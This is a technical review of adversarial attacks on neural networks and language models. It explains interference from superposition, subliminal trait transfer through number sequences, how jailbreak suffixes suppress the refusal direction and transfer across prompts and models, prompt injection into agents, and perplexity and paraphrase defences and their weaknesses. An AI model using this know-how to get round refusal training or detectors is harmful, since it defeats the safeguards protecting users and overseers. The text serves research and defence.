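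The network turns the input $x$ into a shorter vector $h = W_e x$ and gives class $c$ the score $w_c^\top h$. With fewer dimensions than classes, the class directions have to overlap. Suppose that the attacker wants to raise the score of class $k$ above that of class $j$ by adding a small change $\delta$ to the input. The gap between the scores changes by

$$(w_k - w_j)^\top W_e\,\delta = g^\top \delta, \qquad g = W_e^\top (w_k - w_j).$$

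For a given length of $\delta$, the product $g^\top \delta$ is largest when $\delta$ points in the same direction as $g$. The best attack is therefore proportional to $W_e^\top(w_k - w_j)$.

The attack therefore changes the evidence for a third class in proportion to how much that class's direction overlaps with $w_k - w_j$. One of the paper's examples has three classes in two dimensions, where the network writes and reads each class along the same direction. Class 1 is $(1, 0)$, class 2 is $(0, 1)$ and class 3 is $(0.71, -0.71)$. The best attack for turning class 1 into class 2 changes the evidence for class 1 by −1 unit, for class 2 by +1 and for class 3 by −1.41. Class 3 changes the most, even though it is neither the original class nor the target. If class 3 instead points along $(0.71, 0.71)$, the best attack does not change the evidence for it.

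Stevinson and colleagues compared this prediction with the attacks that a standard gradient search found. The cosine similarity between the predicted and actual attacks was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. For random changes, it was about zero.

The match is less surprising than it looks because the search follows the gradient, and in a linear network the gradient of the gap between two scores is exactly $W_e^\top(w_k - w_j)$, with or without superposition. A search that used no gradients is a more independent check. In the largest network, its attacks had a cosine similarity of 0.55 with the prediction.

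The controls provide stronger evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the correct answer. When the researchers forced one class to stay perpendicular to the others, attacks between the remaining classes did not change the evidence for that class.

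Task difficulty is unlikely to be the only reason networks with more classes are vulnerable. A network with 10 classes in 5 dimensions had 87.2% accuracy under attack, while one with only 8 classes in 2 dimensions had 11.1%.

### Why the same attack can work on two networks

The same geometry could explain why attacks transfer between networks. If one network's feature directions are a rotated copy of another's, the overlaps between features are the same in both, and so is the best attack. A full explanation would also need to show why separately trained networks would arrive at the same arrangement.

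Stevinson and colleagues propose that the training data determine which features overlap in a network. Overlap causes the most trouble between features that often occur together, so a network learns to keep those features apart. If no features tend to occur together, many arrangements are equally good and each network learns one by chance, whereas strong correlations leave fewer good arrangements. The researchers trained networks on three kinds of data and tested attacks made for one network on another.

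| Correlations in the training data | Similarity of feature geometry (6 classes, 2 dimensions) | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 5% |
| Classes linked in pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| All classes linked in a ring | 0.92 | 98% |

This matters for the dispute over whether non-robust features are real, because these attacks transfer even though the altered input still belongs to its original class. In the three-class example, the attack adds some evidence for class 2, but its largest change lowers the evidence for class 3, which doesn't make the input a better example of class 2. Transfer therefore doesn't prove that every part of an attack is evidence for the target class, since some of it may exploit only how networks store features. That arrangement reflects which things occur together in the data, though, so it isn't a random accident of one network.

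### Interference in image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches. They inserted a narrow layer just before the network's final scores and varied its width. For each attack, they used the overlaps between class directions to predict how the scores of the other classes would change. For example, an attack that changed the network's answer from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse".

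The table shows the results for CIFAR-10. A correlation of 1 would mean that the overlaps predict the side effects perfectly. The accuracy figures come from a separate set of tests with the same attack size.

| Width of the narrow layer | Average overlap between classes | Correlation with predicted side effects | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
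| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation falls as the overlaps shrink, as the theory predicts. But the design accounts for part of the high correlation at width 2. When ten class scores depend on only two numbers, there are few ways to move from one class to another, and each has largely fixed side effects.

The last column is stronger evidence against the idea that superposition explains most adversarial examples. Interference at this layer, measured by the overlap between classes, fell by four-fifths, but accuracy under attack hardly changed. The researchers present this as evidence that the narrow layer's limited capacity isn't the only cause of the vulnerability. Earlier layers may still have plenty of interference, or the network may have some other weakness.

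Stevinson and colleagues say their experiments show that superposition is sufficient to create adversarial examples, not that it is necessary. They expect an attack to exploit whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the input.

The effect also occurs without an artificially narrow layer. When the researchers increased the weight decay in vision transformers that had no such layer, this reduced the number of dimensions the activations effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation with the predicted side effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

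But their explanation of transfer may not extend to stronger classifiers. Networks trained only on CIFAR-10 consistently placed similar classes, such as cats and dogs, close together across training runs. A network first trained on millions of other images classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, but it arranged the classes differently each time. Such networks have no common geometry for an attack to exploit, at least in the final layer.

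### Numbers that make a model prefer owls

A language model's output matrix is an obvious place to look for interference, because over 100,000 token directions may share a few thousand dimensions there. Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025) suggested in *It's Owl in the Numbers* that some pairs of tokens become entangled in this matrix, so that making one more likely also makes the other more likely.

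*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reports the odd result it is named for. A model that preferred owls wrote out sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, although the numbers had no apparent connection with birds.

Zur and colleagues first told Qwen-2.5 7B Instruct that it loved owls and asked for its favourite animal. The most likely answer was "owl", but they looked further down the list for numbers whose probability had also risen, such as "087". They then reversed the experiment, telling the model that it loved the number 087, and "owl" rose from a probability of 1% to become one of the five most likely answers. The number 23 had a much larger effect on "cat", raising its probability from 1% to 90%. The method worked for 12 of 18 animals.

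These prompts are readable, unlike an adversarial suffix, but their effect is just as hard to guess. The effect could plausibly be an example of interference in a real language model. However, Zur and colleagues didn't test whether overlapping directions in the output matrix cause it, and later work suggests that the overlap accounts for only a small part of it.

Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, compared 18 animals with 1,110 numbers in two Llama 3.1 models. If overlap is responsible, numbers whose output directions are closer to that of "owl" should promote owls more. They did, but the average correlation was only 0.188 in the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.108 in the 70-billion-parameter model. Squaring these correlations shows that overlap accounts for about 4% and 1% of the variation.

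Entanglement should also work in both directions, so numbers that become more likely when a model favors owls should also make "owl" more likely. Here the correlations between the two directions were about 0.11 and 0.08. They were slightly negative in two small Qwen3 models, which split a three-digit number into several tokens. A weak average is consistent with a few strong pairs like "23" and "cat", but it suggests that those pairs are exceptions.

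Another of Velmurugan's experiments suggests a cause earlier in the network. He ran the model on two prompts with different numbers and copied the activation vector at the last position from one run into the other. When he did this halfway through the larger model, the animal scores largely followed the copied vector. But when he applied the output matrix to activations from different depths, the preference for particular animals reached half its final strength only about three-quarters of the way through. The vector therefore largely determined the answer before its overlap with the animals' output directions could reveal it.

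Subliminal learning also seems to have several causes. Zur and colleagues found that the success rate in GPT-4.1 nano fell from 60% to about 28% when they excluded numbers to which the first model gave a low probability. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* reports that the transfer depends on a few points in the data where models with different preferences would have chosen different tokens, and that it doesn't require general entanglement between tokens.

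*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) gives entanglement a larger role, at least in some settings. In one artificial setup, removing the overlap in the output matrix stopped the preference from passing to the second model. With number sequences like those of Cloud and colleagues, overlap had a causal effect, but not the main one.

### Steering with unrelated features

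Interference could also occur between internal features. *Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues, 2025) used sparse autoencoders to find features in two very small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, then picked pairs with unrelated descriptions but overlapping directions. Adding one feature's direction to the activations made tokens associated with the other more likely, and the effect grew with the overlap. This comes close to demonstrating the formula directly, since adding $v_i$ to the activations must change the reading along $v_j$ by their cosine. The experiment shows that this change also affects the output.

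Chatbot users can't edit a model's activations, so the test that used text is more relevant to the study of optimized inputs. Gong and colleagues took snippets that strongly activated an interfering feature in both small models and placed them before prompts for larger models. The table shows how often this brought a token of the target type, such as a place name, into the 30 most likely next tokens.

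| Model | Target | Text for the target feature | Text for interfering features | Random text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Places | 33.8% | 20.8% | 18.2% |
| | Numbers | 56.0% | 31.9% | 30.6% |
| | Science | 49.7% | 20.1% | 17.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Places | 10.2% | 12.7% | 10.7% |
| | Numbers | 48.4% | 29.9% | 27.2% |
| | Science | 46.8% | 20.4% | 20.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Places | 37.2% | 28.2% | 24.5% |
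| | Numbers | 25.6% | 8.9% | 7.1% |
| | Science | 67.3% | 48.2% | 42.2% |

Interfering text outperformed random text every time, but by at most six percentage points. For several other kinds of target, the advantage was not clear. Even so, overlaps found in tiny models had some effect on a model with 70 billion parameters. The effect is much smaller than that of an adversarial suffix that turns a refusal into an answer. But Gong and colleagues didn't optimize the text, and a search that could combine many such small effects might achieve much more.

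Some features that seem unrelated may also be connected. Gong and colleagues asked two language models to look for a deeper connection in about 459,000 overlapping pairs of features, and at least one model found a plausible connection in 27.7% of them. One pair that both models labeled unrelated linked Beethoven with expressions of frustration. The researchers suggest that texts about Beethoven often mention his deafness and suffering. If so, the overlap reflects a real association in the training data, and calling it interference would be misleading.

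The formula assumes that the effects of different directions add up, which may not be true. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that made a language model do four different tasks, depending on how strongly he added it. He also found pairs of vectors that each made the model do one task when added alone, but a third, unrelated task when added together. A search for adversarial text could find combinations like these too. The cosines between features would not predict them, so an unrelated pattern can trigger a meaningful behaviour without the kind of interference seen in the toy models.

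### What if most neurons are clean?

Late in 2026, several researchers challenged the idea of superposition, which holds that networks store unrelated concepts on top of one another. Much of the original evidence for it came from neurons that seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The best-known of these neurons, in an image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

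In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that he and others had misread this evidence. In 2019, he had helped find the circuit that researchers first used to illustrate superposition. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. The superposition account requires a later part of the network to recover the car feature from those neurons, and he now thinks none does. He also retrained the old image classifier that contained the circuit, making ordinary improvements to its design but keeping the same size and training data. After retraining, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer made sense, compared with almost none before. Neurons in smaller versions represented broader categories, such as cars in general rather than particular types, and didn't mix unrelated things.

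Cammarata splits each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B into two halves, its positive and negative activations, and estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job. About another 7% have two related jobs. He warns that the figure depends on what counts as one job and how far one looks into weak activations.

Other work supports the broad claim. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computations can be described with as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to the output instead of what activates it, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, is active for two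 unrelated facts, one about the author of the fourth Gospel and one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper, but it promotes the name "John" for both.

Interference could still explain much of the effect even if every neuron had exactly one job, because the features in the formula are directions in a shared space, and the directions of such neurons can overlap. The vision transformer that Stevinson and colleagues used has 12 layers with 1,536 neurons each. All 18,432 neurons write to a residual stream with only 384 dimensions, so their outputs cannot all be perpendicular. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, similarly expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not among the neurons. The residual stream is also where researchers usually measure the refusal direction.

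*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes how this overlap may create large effective connections between unrelated features, because features affect one another through the narrow residual stream. Such a connection may do no harm on ordinary text, because the two features are never active together. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections went unused across millions of tokens. An optimized input could, in principle, activate both features in such a pair at once.

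That possibility also limits what tests on ordinary text can establish. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that keeping only the most active 8% or so of the neurons in the chosen parts of a Qwen model raised the model's prediction error by just 2.9%. Neurons that can be ignored on ordinary text may still matter on a string designed to activate them. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to both works, points out that people turned to interpretability partly to anticipate behaviour in unexpected situations, so the choice of test prompts matters.

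The number of active neurons may also matter. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed rose about twentyfold. Each active neuron can add a term to the interference sum, although larger models also have more dimensions to keep those terms small.

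If Cammarata is right, researchers could test the interference account directly in a language model. They could list the neurons that an adversarial suffix activates and calculate how much each one contributes along the refusal direction. If interference is the cause, many neurons with unrelated functions should each contribute a little, so switching off any few of them should make little difference. If a few neurons with relevant functions caused most of the change, the suffix would be activating meaningful features in the ordinary way.

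Counting tokens can't replace this test, because one token can activate hundreds of neurons. Even in the evil twins that Melamed and colleagues studied, where a single token often had far more influence than the rest, that token could have acted through many neurons. The test would also depend on the weak activations that make Cammarata's estimate uncertain, since an attack like the one in the worked example would consist almost entirely of them.

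## Why do the same strings work on other prompts and other models?

A suffix optimized for one request may also work on other requests to the same model. It sometimes works on a different model too, even though interference depends on how a particular network arranges its features, and a string that exploits it could easily fail on other networks. These two kinds of transfer are evidence of different things.

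A suffix that works on many requests must act on something the model uses to handle all of them, such as the refusal direction, rather than only on the wording of the original request. It may still exploit a quirk of that one model. If it also works on a second model, it can't depend on a quirk unique to the first, but both models may have learned the same accidental pattern from similar data, as image classifiers can.

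### From one request to another

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues studied four small chat models. For each of 100 harmful requests, they ran GCG 100 times from different random starts, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried each suffix on the other 99 requests, which made 990,000 combinations per model. A language model judged the replies, and a human checker agreed with 98.65% of 2,000 sampled verdicts.

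Several requests could be broken by many different suffixes, and some suffixes worked on many requests. A few suffixes failed on the request they were optimized for but worked on others. That would be odd if a suffix had to carry information about its own request, as an evil twin does.

The researchers described each combination with three numbers. Let $\hat r$ be the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, and let $a$ and $a'$ be the activations at the end of the instruction without and with the suffix. Then

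$$s = \hat r^\top a, \qquad \Delta = \hat r^\top a - \hat r^\top a', \qquad \delta = \big\| (a' - a) + \Delta\, \hat r \big\|.$$

*Refusal connectivity*, $s$, is how strongly the request alone activates the refusal direction. *Suffix push*, $\Delta$, is how much the suffix lowers that activation. *Orthogonal shift*, $\delta$, is the size of the change the suffix makes at right angles to the refusal direction.

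Suppose a model has three activations, $\hat r = (0.8, 0.6, 0)$, and a suffix moves a request from $a = (7, 4, 1)$ to $a' = (3, 1, 5)$. The connectivity is $a \cdot \hat r = 5.6 + 2.4 = 8$. With the suffix, it falls to $a' \cdot \hat r = 2.4 + 0.6 = 3$, so the push is $8 - 3 = 5$. The change in activations is $a' - a = (-4, -3, 4)$. Adding back the push, $5\hat r = (4, 3, 0)$, leaves $(0, 0, 4)$, which has length 4, so the orthogonal shift is 4.

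### What predicts success?

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how each measure relates to the probability $P$ that a suffix works:

$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s + \beta_2 \Delta + \beta_3 \delta + \cdots$$

The omitted terms are products of the measures, along with adjustments for individual requests and suffixes. The researchers put all three measures on a common scale, so each coefficient gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in that measure.

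| | Qwen2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Variation explained by the measures | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |

In Qwen, the coefficient of 3.05 means that one more standard deviation of push multiplies the odds of success by $e^{3.05}$, or about 21. For an average request and suffix, this raises the probability of success from about 3% to 39%. In Llama 3.2, the odds rise only about 2.9-fold, which raises the probability from 0.14% to 0.41%. The three measures also explain much less of the variation in Llama 3.2, only 19%. Adding adjustments for individual requests and suffixes raises that share to 66%, so the three measures do not capture much of what makes a suffix succeed on this model.

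Orthogonal shift looks more important when tested alone than alongside the others. Alone, larger shifts went with more success in all four models, but once the researchers accounted for push, the coefficient turned negative in Vicuna and Llama 2. Suffixes that push hard against refusal probably tend to change other things too, so a large shift may partly reflect a large push.

The signs of the other two coefficients in the table are what we would expect if success depended only on the refusal reading that remains once the suffix is in place. That reading is connectivity minus push, which is $8 - 5 = 3$ in the example. Higher connectivity would raise it and make success less likely, while a larger push would lower it and make success more likely.

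The regression can't establish a cause because, as in the Qwen 1.8B experiment, a low final reading may be a sign of compliance rather than its cause. By intervening on attention heads, Yin and colleagues showed that such a push can make a model comply, but not that this is why suffixes transfer.

Similarity of meaning between two requests barely predicted whether a suffix that worked on one would work on the other. It explained at most 4.8% of the variation when measured with the model's own activations, and at most 0.6% when measured with a separate model of sentence meaning. This fits the idea that suffixes act on something common to many requests, such as refusal, rather than on their subject matter.

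Strings can also transfer between prompts in tasks that don't involve refusal. Liu and colleagues took their suffixes for Jev, the model that returns probabilities instead of text, and tried each one on eight other datasets, each with its own question, such as whether a news item was about sport or a patent was about chemistry. On average, a suffix changed the answer for 18% of documents in another dataset. It changed at least half of the answers in 11 of the 72 combinations and fewer than a fifth in 51. Some transfer is to be expected, because Jev's suffixes usually contained a word for the wrong answer, and the same word can answer many yes-or-no questions.

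### How well do strings transfer between models?

Early results suggested that strings transferred well between models. In 2023, Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes on smaller open models and reported success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Claude.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) repeated the procedure in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* and tested the strings on 13 open models. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4, and results on the open models were inconsistent. The strings did not increase harmful replies from Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B or one version of Starling 7B. Developers had trained all three for safety with preference optimization, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse replies. Strings didn't transfer reliably even between the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter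 versions of Llama 2.

Some of these failures are poor evidence about whether the models share features, because the strings were weak to begin with. When Meade and colleagues optimized strings directly on the larger Llama 2 model, that model's harmful replies rose by only 4 percentage points on average. They stress that their results show only that GCG doesn't reliably find transferable strings, not that none exist.

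Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tested more recent models and found that transfer differed sharply between model families. Their paper, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, studies prompt injection, in which text planted in an email or web page makes an AI agent do something its user didn't ask for. They optimized gibberish around a plain instruction on Qwen3-4B, then tried the cases that had worked there at least once on seven other models. The table shows how often the agent carried out the planted instruction.

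| Model | Strings made for one task | Strings made for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in the search) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

Hofer and colleagues conclude that such strings are largely specific to a model family. But some of the success within the Qwen family may not come from the optimized tokens, because an agent may obey the plain instruction regardless of the gibberish around it. On Qwen3-4B, the instruction alone worked about 25% of the time in one of the four settings and about 20% in another.

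Every model from outside the family was also a commercial system, which complicates the comparison. GPT-5 resists attacks in general. Even the best readable attack, developed against GPT-5 itself, succeeded only 4.7% of the time, so its low score in the table may reflect strong defences as much as different features. A fairer test would include open models from other families that are about as easy to attack as Qwen.

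A model can be vulnerable to strings optimized on other models. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) tried GCG prompts from 19 other models on Mistral-7B, and 36% worked.

### Similar outputs or similar representations?

Zou and colleagues suggested that their strings worked so well on GPT models because they had optimized them on Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Training a model on another model's replies might also give it the other model's weaknesses.

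In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) proposed another early explanation, a geometric one in which a trigger behaves like an embedding of the text it leads the model to write. In GPT-2, they averaged the final-layer vectors over each trigger's tokens and compared these averages with those of various sentences. The triggers lay closest to their target texts and to other texts on the same subject. If two models both place texts on the same subject close together, a trigger might work on both.

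The evidence for this explanation is thin, because some triggers contained obvious words from the subject, which would place them close to texts about it anyway. A trigger made to produce claims that the Earth is flat also lay close to sentences denying this, and sometimes led the model to write them, so it seems to have captured the topic better than the claim. The explanation fits less well for suffixes meant to prevent refusals, because they have to work on requests about many topics.

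Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested the role of similar representations more directly. They gave 20 open models the same 10,000 ordinary prompts and found, for each prompt, the 100 others whose activations were closest to it. Let $G_1$ and $G_2$ be the sets of all such neighbouring pairs in two models. Their similarity is

$$m = \frac{|G_1 \cap G_2|}{|G_1 \cup G_2|}.$$

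For example, suppose one model places a question about bread nearest to questions about cake, pizza and ovens, and another places it nearest to questions about cake, pizza and flour. The models share two of the four different neighbours, which gives 0.5 for that question.

A jailbreak's strength on one model was always a good predictor of whether it worked on another when the two models had highly similar representations, but only sometimes when the similarity was low. Similar representations therefore seem to help jailbreaks transfer without being necessary for it. This comparison used 33 existing jailbreak methods, including role-play and translation, so it isn't specific to gibberish.

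To test cause and effect, Angell and colleagues took three pairs of models from different families and trained one model in each pair on the other's replies to harmless instructions. They also included the trained model's own refusals so that it would remain safe. The models' representations became more alike, with $m$ rising from 0.28 to 0.42 in one pair. Jailbreaks, including newly made GCG suffixes, also transferred better. This supports the suggestion about Vicuna, but imitation makes both the replies and the representations more alike, so the experiment can't show which matters.

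Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, argue that what matters is how similarly two models map inputs to outputs. They illustrate this with two networks that always give the same output but use different internal coordinates. The first turns an input $x$ into a vector $\phi(x)$ and outputs $w^\top \phi(x)$. The second transforms that vector with an invertible matrix $Q$ and compensates when it reads the result:

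$$(Q^\top w)^\top \big(Q^{-1}\phi(x)\big) = w^\top \phi(x).$$

Any change to the input affects both networks equally, so the attack transfers perfectly. But if an attacker adds a vector $v$ directly to the internal representation, the first output changes by $w^\top v$ and the second by $w^\top Q v$. For example, if $w = v = (1, 0)$ and $Q$ is a quarter turn, then $Qv = (0, 1)$, so the attack changes the first output by 1 and the second not at all. For a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, the best attack on the first network has on average about 1.2% as much effect on the second, and half the time the effect is in the opposite direction.

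Experiments on real models fit this account. Gupta and colleagues optimized vectors and fed them into language models in place of token embeddings. The vectors worked on the model under attack but mostly failed on other models with embeddings of the same size. A text string avoids this problem because each model converts the tokens into its own coordinates.

The two explanations partly overlap. If $Q$ is a rotation, it leaves the distances between prompts unchanged, so Angell and colleagues' measure would give the two networks a perfect score of 1. The networks would then share both their outputs and, by that measure, their representations. To separate the explanations, researchers would need models that give similar replies but group prompts differently.

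### When similarity fails to predict transfer

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues found that suffixes made on Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen more often than the reverse. Neither kind of similarity can explain this difference, because two models are equally similar in both directions. Llama 3.2 is much harder to jailbreak, which could account for the difference on its own. Suffixes from Qwen succeeded on Llama 3.2 so rarely that no predictor in the regression was significant. For suffixes transferred from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, push again had the largest coefficient, at 1.34.

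Wertheizer and colleagues found that similarity also fails to predict shared weaknesses across model families. They compared the success of GCG suffixes with several measures of how similarly two models represent prompts. Within a family, more similar models shared more weaknesses, with a rank correlation of 0.91 on the main measure. Between families, that correlation was −0.34, and three other measures also gave negative correlations, perhaps because differences in how well the target models resist attacks outweigh similarity. Angell and colleagues' results would be less sensitive to such differences because they measured whether the same jailbreaks did best on both models, not how many succeeded.

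Wertheizer and colleagues based a defence on the similarity between models. They trained models to represent harmful requests differently from a chosen second model, and transfer fell to between 0% and 1.1% in all five models tested, including a drop from 36% to 1.1% on Mistral. But the training also moved harmful requests towards the refusal direction, and the defended models also generally resisted attacks optimized directly on them. Being less similar to another model wouldn't explain that resistance, so the defence may work largely by strengthening refusal.

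There is better evidence that models share a representation of refusal itself. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) compared transformers with Falcon-Mamba, a language model that carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. They gave both kinds of model the same prompts and looked for a single rotation that would line up their activations. A rotation can't stretch or bend the space, so it can't create a match between unrelated arrangements of activations.

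With the rotation in place, a probe trained to detect harmful requests in one model also worked in the other. It scored 0.75 on a held-out category of requests, where chance is 0.5 and the second model's own probe scored 0.78. Fitting the rotation to mismatched prompts lowered the score to 0.33. The researchers also carried the refusal direction from one model into the other and removed it there. This stopped refusals about as well as removing the second model's own refusal direction, while removing a random direction had much less effect. The result was weaker for RWKV-6, a model with yet another design.

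A shared refusal direction gives a suffix the same signal to suppress in different models, but a string that lowers that signal in one model may leave it unchanged in another, because each has its own embeddings and attention heads, and often its own vocabulary. This could explain why the strings that suppress refusal transfer so unevenly even though models represent refusal so similarly. Measuring the suffix push in the second model, for strings that work there and strings that don't, would test this explanation.

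## What does filtering out strange-looking text achieve?

Software can usually recognise an adversarial suffix because it looks nothing like ordinary writing, and the simplest defences rely on this. Some reject improbable text before the model answers it. Others alter the prompt slightly, assuming that the change will break an optimized string but not an ordinary request.

### Measuring how improbable a text is

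A perplexity filter scores a text $x$ of $n$ tokens with a language model, often one much smaller than the model it protects:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right).$$

Here $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability of each token given the ones before it. Suppose the four tokens of "The soup was cold" have probabilities of 0.1, 0.01, 0.5 and 0.2. Their product is 0.0001, and the fourth root of that, 0.1, is the typical probability of a token. The perplexity is one divided by this typical probability, or 10. Four tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary might have probabilities of 0.0001, 0.00001, 0.001 and 0.0001, which gives a perplexity of 10,000. A filter with a threshold of 1,000 would pass the sentence and block the random string.

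Averaging perplexity over a whole prompt can hide a short stretch of random text. A prompt with 60 ordinary tokens at a perplexity of 10 and 20 random tokens at a perplexity of 10,000 scores only about 56 overall. A windowed filter therefore scores short stretches separately and flags the prompt if any of them exceeds the threshold.

### The first tests

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both kinds of filter on GCG suffixes for five chat models of the time. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a standard list of plainly worded harmful requests, so the filter passed all of those requests and left the model to refuse them. With a suffix attached, at most 1% of requests got through on any model.

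The filters also flagged ordinary requests. On average, the plain filter flagged 6.3% of the prompts in AlpacaEval and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. Because attacks are rare, most flagged prompts would be harmless. If 100 of 100,000 requests are attacks and the plain filter catches them all, it also flags about 6,300 harmless requests, which make up more than 98% of the total flagged. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to drop roughly one in ten ordinary requests, and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences.

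Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 1,407 prompts made with GCG. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Those ordinary prompts were often very short, whereas GCG makes a prompt longer by adding a suffix. A classifier that used both perplexity and length caught 355 of the 359 machine-made attacks in the test set, but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks.

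### Newer and harder tests

Raw gibberish is still easy to detect. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) examined 128 strings made by a GCG-based method for identifying a developer's own model. Perplexity, measured with a one-billion-parameter model, separated these strings almost perfectly from real chatbot queries.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, ran a harder test on six open models. They collected 1,012 prompts with optimized suffixes, many of them fairly fluent, and 1,012 harmless prompts chosen to have perplexities similar to those of the fluent ones. They scored detectors by F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that flags every prompt in this test scores 0.67.

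Perplexity over the whole prompt also scored 0.67, as the choice of harmless prompts more or less guaranteed. The best windowed filter for each model scored between 0.74 and 0.83. The researchers' own detector, which looks for a lasting change partway through the prompt, scored between 0.77 and 0.85. At each token, it measures how uncertain the model is about what comes next and compares this with the model's typical uncertainty on the developer's fixed instructions. If $Z_t$ is the standardized difference, the detector keeps a running total

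$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t)$$

and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Differences of 0.5, −1, 0.8 and −0.6 give totals of 0.5, 0, 0.8 and 0.2, so ordinary ups and downs don't accumulate. Four differences of 1 in a row give a total of 4.

The running total seems to matter more than using uncertainty as the signal. In LLaMA-2-7B, replacing uncertainty with the improbability of each token raised the F1 score from 0.82 to 0.87. A fairly fluent suffix may therefore be detectable from a long run of slightly unexpected tokens, even when no single token stands out. But the detector's advantage over windowed perplexity disappeared when Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested it on a family of attacks they had excluded when setting the threshold.

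### Altering the prompt

Other defences alter the prompt without trying to recognise an attack. Jain and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each prompt before the protected model answered it. In a separate test, they kept every character but randomly split tokens into smaller ones, so that "studying" might become "study" and "ing". The table shows how often two models complied with harmful requests.

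| Model | Plain request | With suffix | With suffix, tokens split | With suffix, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5–6% | 79% | 52% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31% | 95–96% | 52% | 33% |

Paraphrasing removed almost all of the suffix's effect. A paraphrase keeps a text's meaning, so the suffixes evidently had little meaning that GPT-3.5 could express in other words. Duan and colleagues, by contrast, designed their unreadable sentences for models to translate back into English. Some of the drop came from GPT-3.5's own safety training, because the model sometimes refused a harmful request instead of paraphrasing it.

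Paraphrasing reduced the quality of replies to ordinary requests by 10–15%, partly because GPT-3.5 occasionally answered a request instead of rewording it. Splitting tokens also reduced quality, lowering Vicuna's win rate on AlpacaEval from 54.4% to 47.6% and Guanaco's from 53.2% to 48.9%.

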